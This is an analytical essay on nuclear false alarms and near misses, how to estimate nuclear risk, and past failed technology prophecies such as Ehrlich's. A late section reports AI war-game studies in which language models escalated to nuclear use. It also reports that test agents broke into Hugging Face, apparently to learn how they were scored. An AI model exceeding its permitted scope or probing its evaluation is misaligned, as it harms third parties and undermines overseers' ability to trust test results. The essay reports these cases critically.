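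Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. NORAD officers later said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was probably false. The simulation could put missiles on a screen but could not make a radar detect any. Lewis and colleagues write that NORAD confirmed the error by checking a radar used to detect submarine-launched missiles.

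The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the American reply was "gratuitously snotty". In a memo that may never have reached the secretary of state, he wrote that false alerts were not rare, and he worried about complacency.

The next serious alarm came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. The display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officers called NORAD, which had detected nothing. As a precaution, the controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union. Later, the Pentagon's screen also showed missiles coming from submarines.

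The cause was a failing 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the same form as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because they had no display of the outgoing messages.

According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Three days later, engineers trying to find the fault reproduced it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

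One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, an aide phoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, the aide phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

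The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, and Gates blames an exercise tape, which also points to November. Lewis and colleagues date it to June 1980, which seems more likely. The June alarm happened in the middle of the night, and a chip that replaced zeros with 2s could easily have produced the number 2,200.

Hart and Goldwater insisted that "in no way" had the United States been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. This is convincing for the command posts, where no sensor supported the warning and the officers never called the conference that would have included the president. The White House may have come closer. If Brzezinski received his phone calls that night, he was already convinced that the United States had to retaliate and was about a minute from calling Carter. The senators were more worried that real missiles might arrive while everyone was looking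 for the source of bad data.

The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured. He argues that the same fault could have had worse results during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, and that it pointed to deeper problems in the command system's design. A 1981 government audit, the Comptroller General's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, supports this view. It found that the system fell short of its requirements because of poor management and unsuitable computers.

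### Stanislav Petrov and five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow. A new Soviet satellite system had reported the launch of an American missile, and it then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was covering for a sick colleague. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real.

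Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed what the satellite probably detected. The satellite was almost 32,000 kilometres up, pointed across the edge of the Earth towards the missile fields in Montana. It was in a straight line with an American missile base and the Sun. High clouds above the base may have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, which registered it as the hot gas of a rocket. The researchers call this a guess, but it fits the date, close to the autumn equinox, when such an alignment can occur.

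Petrov had little time and conflicting evidence. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, and data from the system's other satellites matched it. But the operators saw no missiles through the satellites' telescopes. Ground radar had not confirmed the attack either, though it could not detect missiles until they came over the horizon.

He also expected the Americans to begin a war with a massive strike, and decided that nobody would start one with just five missiles. He knew that engineers had rushed the system into service, and he had spent weeks correcting errors in its main computer. The high reliability rating made him more suspicious, because he doubted that the system's warning could be so reliable under those conditions. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

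Pavel Podvig, one of the three researchers, has since argued that the Soviet Union was not ready to launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded. Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s they were moving towards firing while an attack was under way, but under either plan they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Many accounts call Petrov the man who saved the world, but that would be true only if the Soviet Union had been ready to launch on warning.

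Podvig also points out that Petrov was near the bottom of a long chain. The computer automatically sent its alarm to the command centres of the early-warning army, the air defence forces and the General Staff, and only those at the top could decide to act. Podvig is certain that somebody would have recognised the mistake. If nobody had, the most drastic step would have been a "preliminary command", which would have prepared the missile forces to receive a launch order without firing any missiles.

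Podvig's correction to the popular story is the best available, but it assumes that Soviet leaders would have followed their plans during an apparent attack. He and two co-authors had written in 2000 that the arrangements for authorising a launch were unclear. A preliminary command would also have removed one obstacle to a real launch, so a second error might have been more dangerous. Podvig admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Petrov didn't know either, and Podvig praises him for rejecting the computer's warning when the system's designers were proud of leaving the assessment to the machine.

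Other historians now mostly place the incident between a routine fault and a narrow escape. A later Chatham House study is inconsistent. It states that the alarm "could very easily" have led to nuclear war, yet agrees that the Soviet plan was probably to wait until an attack was under way. Valery Yarynich, a retired officer who knew the command system well, said that Soviet false alarms were also common. Petrov's superiors therefore had their own reasons to be sceptical.

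Petrov believed the investigators who questioned him afterwards wanted a scapegoat, because rewarding him would have meant blaming the scientists who had built the satellites.

### Able Archer 83

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the decision to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion. Relations were already bad. In March, President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. New American missiles were due to arrive in West Germany within weeks.

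The claim that the exercise nearly caused a war began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent an urgent telegram reporting an alert at American bases, and that Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. A KGB project called RYaN, which looked for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear strike, had supposedly added to this fear.

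The strongest official support came in 1990 from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advised the president on intelligence. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published the board's secret report. The board had consulted hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

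Much of the board's evidence was about what Soviet forces did. They flew more than 36 intelligence flights and grounded other aircraft from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The board thought at least some of these forces were preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO strike.

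Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity during the exercise. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether American forces should raise their own alert. Perroots thought the evidence was too thin and suggested watching for changes instead, and Minter agreed. The board called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", since Perroots did not know how far the Soviet alert had gone. He later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known. His complaint on retiring in 1989 led the board to investigate.

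Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) examines the question from the Soviet side, using archives in the Soviet Union's former allies and interviews with Soviet officers. He argues that American documents can show only that some Americans thought the Soviets were frightened.

East German and Czechoslovak intelligence knew a great deal about the Able Archer exercise and were calm about it. An East German report described the script in detail and explained that it did not reflect what NATO thought was about to happen. The Czechoslovak account took up little more than a page. RYaN was still mainly a research project on using computers in intelligence work, and its staff did not finalize its list of 292 warning signs until 1986.

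The timing also counts against the war scare. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. If Soviet commanders had expected a real attack under cover of the exercise, they would hardly have ended the alert then. The ruling Politburo held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. Miles found nothing in the archives to confirm Gordievsky's telegram. He suspects that Gordievsky misread the kind of unverified rumour that KGB officers abroad had to report.

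Miles also corrects some details that made the exercise look more threatening. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, took part, but Miles found no evidence that she did. Her diary shows a week of other engagements, including two days of talks in Bonn.

Some historians still think the danger was real. Jones and Barrass (2017) debated this in an exchange of letters in *War Scare*. Nate Jones pointed out that Thatcher was worried enough to ask her ministers how to stop the Soviet Union from overreacting to a misunderstanding. He added that important parts of the American and British files remained secret. Gordon Barrass, who had worked on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, replied that he had studied those concerns at the time. He wrote that many ordinary Soviet people were frightened, but that the leaders and generals closest to the facts did not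 expect an attack.

Miles has the better evidence about the leaders. It is incomplete, because the KGB's archives are still closed and East German officers' reports cannot show everything their Soviet colleagues thought. He explains the alerts as partly a show of readiness and partly a precaution during a Soviet national holiday. This explains a higher state of alert better than it explains the movement of weapons by helicopter, which the board believed had happened. Some local commanders may well have been more nervous than the leaders in Moscow.

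Perroots therefore probably didn't stop a war that was about to begin, but his advice could still have mattered. Soviet observers were calm because the exercise followed a script they knew, and a real American alert would not have been part of that script.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier Norwegian rockets, and on Russian radar it looked like a Trident, the missile carried by American submarines. Norway had written to neighbouring countries, including Russia, on 21 December, giving the launch site, the expected landing areas and a launch window of almost four weeks. Apparently nobody passed this information to the radar station that detected the rocket.

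A single missile would have made little sense as an attempt to destroy Russia, but officers could imagine one being used to prepare for a larger attack, by setting off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere whose pulse might blind Russian radar. In the usual account, which Lewis and colleagues follow, aides brought President Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase within minutes. He spoke by phone with the head of the General Staff for several minutes while they tracked the rocket, until it was clear that it would land outside Russia.

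The later Chatham House study casts doubt on the most dramatic part of the account. Few official records are available, and it is unclear whether Yeltsin learned of the launch immediately, later that day or afterwards. In one version, officials staged the nuclear briefcase's activation the next day so that Yeltsin could show his forces were ready.

Even if Yeltsin did open the briefcase during the rocket's flight, he could not have fired a missile with it. Yarynich explained that the president could only send permission and an order to launch, which military crews had to carry out. The radar had also worked correctly. It had detected a real rocket, and a few more minutes of tracking were enough to show where it was going.

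Relations were also good. The year before, Russia and the United States had agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other. Yeltsin had much less reason to expect an attack than Soviet leaders had in 1983, and the incident looks considerably less dangerous than the one aboard B-59. But if the usual account is right, Yeltsin spent several minutes considering a nuclear response because a letter had not reached a radar station.

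## What the nuclear near misses show about luck and human judgement

Nobody fired a nuclear weapon in any of the thirteen incidents on the Chatham House list. Some scholars put this down partly to luck. Others think the danger was smaller than it looked, because several safeguards stood between a false alarm and a launch and the people in charge were terrified of nuclear war. If skill kept these weapons under control, there is some reason to trust people with other technologies that could end civilisation, but there is much less reason if it was luck.

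### Luck or safeguards

In *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, the historian Martin Sherwin gives luck most of the credit for avoiding nuclear war. In October 1962 he was a junior officer in an American anti-submarine squadron and had custody of its war plans. He grants that Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both badly wanted to avoid war, but thinks this would not have been enough if Vasily Arkhipov had happened to sail on another submarine. Sherwin says that B-59 would have fired its nuclear torpedo without Arkhipov. The evidence doesn't establish this, because nobody knows whether Captain Savitsky would have gone through with it.

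Lewis and colleagues, including the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, take a similar view of the whole list. They write that individuals have prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol, and ask how long this can go on and whether people would do the same in every country with nuclear weapons. Pelopidas has since argued that governments and experts forget the role of luck and so become overconfident about managing the next crisis.

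Scott Sagan reached his view by testing two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. One is that good training, backup systems and learning from mistakes can make accidents extremely rare. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that small faults in very complex systems will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw, and that extra safety devices add to the complexity. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan found that the American nuclear record fitted Perrow's theory better than he had expected. On 28 October 1962, for example, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida, but the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. The station's operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a real satellite came over the horizon.

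The French strategist Bruno Tertrais defended the opposite reading in "On the Brink—Really?" (2017), which reviewed the known close calls and credited the absence of nuclear war to human prudence and the procedures that guard the weapons. Several of the incidents support him. In 1980, American officers noticed within minutes that no sensor confirmed the attack on their screens, and in 1983 the Soviet plan was probably to wait for nuclear explosions before firing. Fear also did much to restrain leaders, and that kind of restraint isn't luck. During the Cuban crisis, Kennedy told his press secretary that 200 million people would die if he made a mistake.

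The choice between the readings depends partly on how many safeguards were left when somebody stopped an incident, and whether the same cause could have defeated all of them. Suppose three officers in a row must each believe a false alarm before anyone launches, and each has a one in ten chance of believing it. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all three are fooled is one in a thousand. But if a crisis has convinced them all that war is coming, so that each has an even chance of believing the alarm, the figure rises to one in eight. The outcome of a false alarm in a quiet year is therefore weak evidence of how the same alarm would have ended in October 1962.

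It also matters whether a typical replacement would have acted the same way. Pavel Podvig is certain that somebody above Stanislav Petrov would have recognised the Soviet satellites' mistake, which suggests that safeguards mattered more than luck in that case. Luck seems to have mattered more aboard B-59, where one man on the tower understood the American signals and a stairway was blocked.

Accidents with the weapons themselves provide further evidence. In January 1961 an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Dan Drollette, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a secret document from 1963 in which the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. This could be read as a safeguard working as its designers intended, but engineers add several safeguards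 so that safety never depends on the last one.

In August 2007, an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear cruise missiles, apparently without the crew knowing that they were nuclear. No one came close to using them, but all the layers of checks meant to prevent such a flight failed.

### What thirteen harmless incidents can prove

A simple calculation shows how much we can infer about the danger from the list. Suppose each incident has the same chance of escalating to nuclear use and that, before looking at the record, we consider every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. After n incidents without escalation, the average estimate of that chance is 1/(n + 2), so thirteen incidents give 1/15, or about 7%.

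The uncertainty around that average is wide.

| Chance that each incident escalates | Chance of thirteen harmless incidents in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% | 88% |
| 7% | 39% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.01% |

The record almost rules out a 50% chance of escalation per incident, and makes anything much above 20% unlikely. But we can't tell from it whether the chance is 1% or 7%, and the difference matters enormously for policy. The next thirteen incidents would have about a 12% chance of including a nuclear attack at the lower rate, and a 61% chance at the higher one.

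The 7% also depends heavily on its starting assumption, that a false alarm is as likely to have a 90% chance of starting a war as a 1% chance. Few people who know how nuclear forces work would begin with that belief. Someone who began with an average estimate of 1%, held about as firmly as if they had already watched a hundred incidents, would lower it only to 0.9% after the thirteen incidents.

The incidents are not independent either. Four of the thirteen belong to the Cuban crisis or its aftermath, and two of those happened on the same day. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 involved the same warning system, the two incidents of autumn 1983 happened in the same tense weeks, and India and Pakistan account for another two. Counting each group once leaves seven separate trials. The average estimate then rises to one in nine, and chances of up to about 31% remain compatible with the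 record. The incidents also differ so much that it makes little sense to assign them all the same chance. Gervase Cowell, who handled a suspicious phone call alone in Moscow, was much further from a nuclear war than Savitsky was.

The list is also incomplete, even for the United States. Sagan suspected he had found only a small part of the American record. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Can’t Trust Gov. Figures About Nuke Close Calls* (2023) reports that the Pentagon's list of accidents with American nuclear weapons omits key events, and that there may be hundreds more accidents.

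On this method, finding hundreds more incidents would hardly change the estimated danger. If there had been 130 harmless incidents instead of thirteen, the estimated chance of escalation would fall to 1 in 132 for each, but there would be ten times as many incidents in the next period of the same length. The chance that at least one of them escalates would be 50%, compared with 48% for thirteen. The method gives roughly even odds of an escalation however many incidents historians find, which is a good reason not to rely on it. Details such as how many safeguards were left in each incident are much better evidence of the danger than the number of incidents.

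Counting years avoids having to decide what qualifies as an incident. Since the first Soviet test in 1949, rival countries have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without using them in war. The same method gives a chance of about 1.3% that they will be used in the next year, and about one in five that they will be used by 2045. This estimate has the same weakness of ignoring everything people know about the weapons, the governments and the times.

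### Histories that nobody survived

Some people think that survivor bias, which also complicates estimates of natural extinction risk, makes even this record look too reassuring. The strategist Kenneth Payne (2026) similarly suggests in *AI Arms and Influence* that the taboo against using nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is because of "survivorship bias", since people can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use.

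This would be a serious problem if every use of nuclear weapons killed everybody. If the chance of nuclear war since 1945 were 1% in a safe world and 50% in a dangerous one, a peaceful record would be about twice as likely in the safe world, so it would be evidence that we live there. But if every nuclear war left no survivors, all living historians in both worlds would see a peaceful record, and it might not help them work out which world they were in. Some philosophers disagree even in this case. Teruji Thomas argued in "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow" (2024) that catastrophes nobody could have observed do not bias estimates in this way.

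Most possible nuclear wars would leave survivors, which makes the selection effect much weaker. Suppose a war would kill half of humanity. In the dangerous world, two thirds of the people now alive would be looking back on peace, compared with nearly everyone in the safe world. The peaceful record would then favour the safe world by about 1.5 to 1, instead of the 2 to 1 expected without a selection effect. If a war would kill a tenth of humanity, the ratio would be 1.9 to 1.

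If a single nuclear torpedo had been fired at American destroyers, billions of people would have survived to write about it. So the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945 is evidence that such attacks are unlikely, and Payne is wrong that people could only have seen crises without nuclear use. He has a stronger case that eighty years is a short record, and that the taboo might still fail under greater pressure than any leader has yet faced. The record is much less informative about the risk of extinction.

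### What nuclear experts expect

Experts can consider details that a count of incidents leaves out. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, surveyed 110 nuclear experts, 41 superforecasters and members of the American public on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among the public.

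The more worried participants pointed to wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of the weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control. The less worried ones trusted deterrence, better safety mechanisms and the rationality of most governments. This was essentially the same argument about luck and safeguards. The median participant thought a war between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, and the median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. But an accidental nuclear explosion would not change the median forecast. If that is right, political conflict is a better guide to the danger than faulty equipment.

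The forecasts are lower than the one in five chance from counting years, but they are for a much larger disaster. The experts' 5% would match that figure if about a quarter of nuclear attacks led to ten million deaths. Earlier surveys also gave high probabilities for smaller events. In 2005, for example, the median forecast of 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, which was the more likely outcome under that forecast.

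Individual estimates vary far more than the medians suggest. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), eight forecasters with excellent records estimated in March 2022 a person's chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, which is four million times higher. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about AI forecasts therefore applies to nuclear forecasts too, even though nuclear experts have decades of history to draw on.

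Even so, the estimates have a practical use. Williams and colleagues asked about "failsafe reviews", in which each nuclear state looks for ways it might use its weapons by accident or mistake. The median expert thought these reviews would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 20%, and that spending $500 million would raise the chance of governments adopting them from 15% to 30%. Given the 5% risk, the money would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points. With at least ten million lives at stake, it would save 15,000 lives on average, at about $33,000 each.

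The superforecasters expected much less benefit from the reviews. Their median estimates were a 1% risk, a 10% cut in that risk, and a rise from 7% to 10% in the chance of adoption. Together these imply 300 lives saved at about $1.7 million each, still well below the $7 million per life in Shulman and Thornley's calculation. Multiplying medians is crude, and this calculation leaves out the cost of running the reviews. But people whose estimates of the danger differ fivefold could still agree to pay for them.

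### Why a narrow escape can make people bolder

In one experiment from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's 2008 paper, *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

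In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices. Tinsley, Dillon and their colleague Peter Madsen described one such test in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011. Participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Three quarters of those who had heard that the rover had come through earlier storms chose to drive on, compared with 13% of those who had heard nothing.

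Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer after near misses even though they gave much the same odds of failure. So they had not necessarily concluded that storms were less dangerous, although surviving several might be a sensible reason to think so.

How people think about a near miss can reverse its effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used examples such as hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risk after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, but more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. A homeowner whose house stayed dry in the last hurricane may decide not to evacuate for the next one, unless she remembers that the water stopped a few centimetres below her door. Tinsley has since written that organisations often fail to make needed changes after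 a near miss, sometimes because of bad leadership and sometimes because of ordinary psychology.

None of these experiments involved nuclear commanders, but Marshall Shulman raised the same worry in 1979, when he warned that officials were becoming complacent about false alerts. A harmless false alarm is a reason to think both that false alarms are more common than one had supposed and that each is less likely to start a war. Someone who had assumed that warning systems never fail should become more worried. An officer who sees a false alarm every month may reasonably be calmer about the next one, provided she doesn't become slower to ask why they keep happening.

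Dramatic retellings may therefore do some good, since the story of one man saving the world makes people see that a disaster almost happened. But when the story is exaggerated, as Petrov's often is, it can lead people to focus on the wrong thing, such as the duty officer's character rather than the quality of the satellites.

### Doubt, disobedience and misperception

In the best-documented cases, doubt mattered more than the disobedience that Lewis and colleagues emphasise. Petrov was doing his job when he assessed the warning. General Perroots gave the advice his commander had asked for. Arkhipov used his authority as a senior officer to call Savitsky back. Cowell came closest to disobedience, because he did not pass on an agreed warning signal to his superiors in London.

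Disobedience also made things worse. On 27 October 1962, as Sherwin recounts, a Soviet commander in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot. The heads of the American armed forces urged Kennedy to bomb the missile site, but he feared that doing so could lead to a world war. Sherwin also believes that an American aircrew broke strict rules by firing live ammunition near B-59. If he is right, American indiscipline helped create the danger that a Soviet officer's good judgement averted that evening.

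The danger in the same case came from misperception. Savitsky mistook signals for an attack and could not check with Moscow, whereas Petrov and the American officers in 1980 could compare a warning with other evidence. Independent information seems to have helped people at least as much as good character. But it doesn't explain everything, because Arkhipov stood under the same searchlights as Savitsky and understood them correctly.

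A later Chatham House study also treats people as both a source of error and a safeguard. It quotes James Kowalski, a US Air Force general, who said, "The greatest risk to my force is doing something stupid." Governments can't ensure that every crew includes someone like Arkhipov, but they can give officers more time, second sources of information and permission to report that a warning looks wrong.

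### Machines and the decision to fire

On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now said something similar.

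The commitment is worth having, but it would have changed little in the thirteen incidents, because people already made the final decision in all of them. The trouble came from information they had received from machines or other people. An AI system that wrote a president's intelligence summary, or ranked the available responses, could strongly influence the decision without controlling a missile. A person is a weak safeguard when they have four minutes to decide and only the computer's analysis to go on.

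To test what advice such systems might give, Jensen and colleagues asked eight language models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios, varying the country and some of the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about a crisis or conflict, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8% and 23% of answers, mostly as threats. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. When the researchers asked the same question five times, changing only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time in just 43% of cases.

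Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 crisis games against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

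At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme that an accident escalated to all-out war. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a time limit, but used them in every game that had one.

In Payne's study, no model chose one of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. The Cuban crisis ended with concessions on both sides. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained both men.

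There are less dramatic explanations. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that models learn about nuclear strategy from published writing, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to fight, because deterrence depends on it. The paper adds that such games are evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a war.

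The design of the game may matter even more. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a few games in which the models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. A few runs can't show whether the goal, the menu or the models caused the escalation in Payne's games. But a government might get much more dangerous advice if it asks an AI how to win a crisis instead of how to end it.

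AI companies have had accidents too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the testers were scoring them. Tinsley and colleagues define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster and, by luck, did not. The break-in did harm Hugging Face, but it was a near miss for a catastrophe only if it could easily have led to one. Nobody has shown how agents trying to learn how they were scored would have gone on to kill large numbers of people. Aboard B-59, by contrast, the weapon was ready and the captain had called for it. A closer comparison is the American false alarm of November 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on live warning displays.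 In both cases, the barrier between a test and the real world failed, which is a good reason to check other barriers before relying on them.

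## How past warnings about technology turned out, and what acting on them cost

Nuclear war hasn't happened but still could, so nobody yet knows whether the people who warned of it were too gloomy. Other warnings about technology and growth are easier to check because they included predicted dates and death tolls. Critics of work on existential risk say these warnings have a terrible record, and that governments did harm by acting on some of them.

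### Ehrlich's famines and Simon's metals

The critics' favourite example is the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich. According to Air & Space Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, his 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb* opened by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and predicted that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death". The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* counts fewer than 9 million famine deaths from 1970 to 2022, compared with about 130 million in the previous hundred years, though it warns that famine has recently been returning.

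Ehrlich's prediction can't be defended by saying it failed because people heeded it. He wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the death rate, and the most important remedy was under way before his book came out. India began importing high-yield wheat seed in the mid-1960s, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) attributes the long decline in famine to higher yields, trade, better health care and less poverty, as well as fewer wars and dictatorships.

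Fear of overpopulation influenced governments. Demsas (2026) writes in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that India sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, sometimes making ration cards conditional on the operation, and that Ehrlich had wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help with such a campaign. It is hard to say how much Ehrlich contributed, because India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's suspension of civil liberties in 1975 made coercion much easier. But Ehrlich had publicly argued for coercion, so he bears some responsibility for making it respectable.

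The physicist Heinz von Foerster made an even more precise forecast. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, recounts that von Foerster and two colleagues expected people to be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They had fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

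In von Foerster's formula for world population, the denominator approaches zero as the year approaches 2026.87, so the predicted population grows without limit. The exact date, 13 November 2026, was partly a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The formula fitted the past well, but it gives about 27 billion people for 2020, more than three times the real number. People had started having fewer children, which the formula didn't allow for.

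The economist Julian Simon thought such forecasts ignored how people respond to shortages. When a material becomes expensive, people use less of it, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?* describes the bet Simon offered Ehrlich. In October 1980 Ehrlich and two partners chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. They bet that the metals' inflation-adjusted price would rise over ten years, and the loser would pay the difference. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. That payment implies the inflation-adjusted price had fallen by about 58%, although Human Progress gives the fall as 36%.

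Simon's victory became a standard argument against pessimism, but he was lucky in the decade the bet covered. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) applied the bet to every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Human Progress replied by measuring the metals' prices in hours of work instead of dollars, and then by excluding periods of war, because the original contract had a war clause.

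| Analysis | How it measured price | Ten-year periods | Periods Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Dollars, adjusted for inflation | 98 | 38.8% |
| Human Progress | Hours of blue-collar work | 110 | 54.2% |
| Human Progress, without wars | Hours of blue-collar work | 73 | 69.9% |

The periods overlap heavily, so each row contains only about ten separate decades of evidence. The results also depend on the start date. Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) reproduces a count by Paul Kedrosky in which Simon won eight of the ten bets starting in the 1980s but only four of those starting in the 1990s. Pricing metals in hours of work also favours Simon, because wages have risen for many reasons unrelated to mining.

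The best evidence for Simon is the price record since 1900. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* reports that Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data found the real prices of the five metals were similar in 1900 and 2022. Over that time, annual copper production rose fortyfold and nickel production 250-fold. If the world had been running out of these metals, such large increases in production should have pushed prices up.

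In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed another bet, on fifteen trends that included global temperature and carbon dioxide in the air. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare. Each side would have done well in the bet it preferred. The planet has warmed since then, but according to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, average life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018. Ehrlich was wrong to assume that environmental damage would quickly cause mass death.

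### What failed prophecies show

In April 2026 the writer Ben Landau-Taylor extended the argument to AI in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. He found no popular fear before the First World War that technology would destroy civilisation, but found one in every generation since. In the early 1930s British politicians said bombers would wipe out European civilisation. Bombers were used in the Second World War, which killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. Fears of nuclear war, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming followed.

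Landau-Taylor thinks these fears spread in a similar way. Careful thinkers show that something could destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme. Others then describe vividly how it might happen within a decade or two, though their arguments for the date are much weaker. Journalists and activists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years, most people lose interest, though no one has refuted the original argument. He accepts that each forecast needs judging on its merits, but thinks the demand for stories of doom is a reason to insist on a complete argument.

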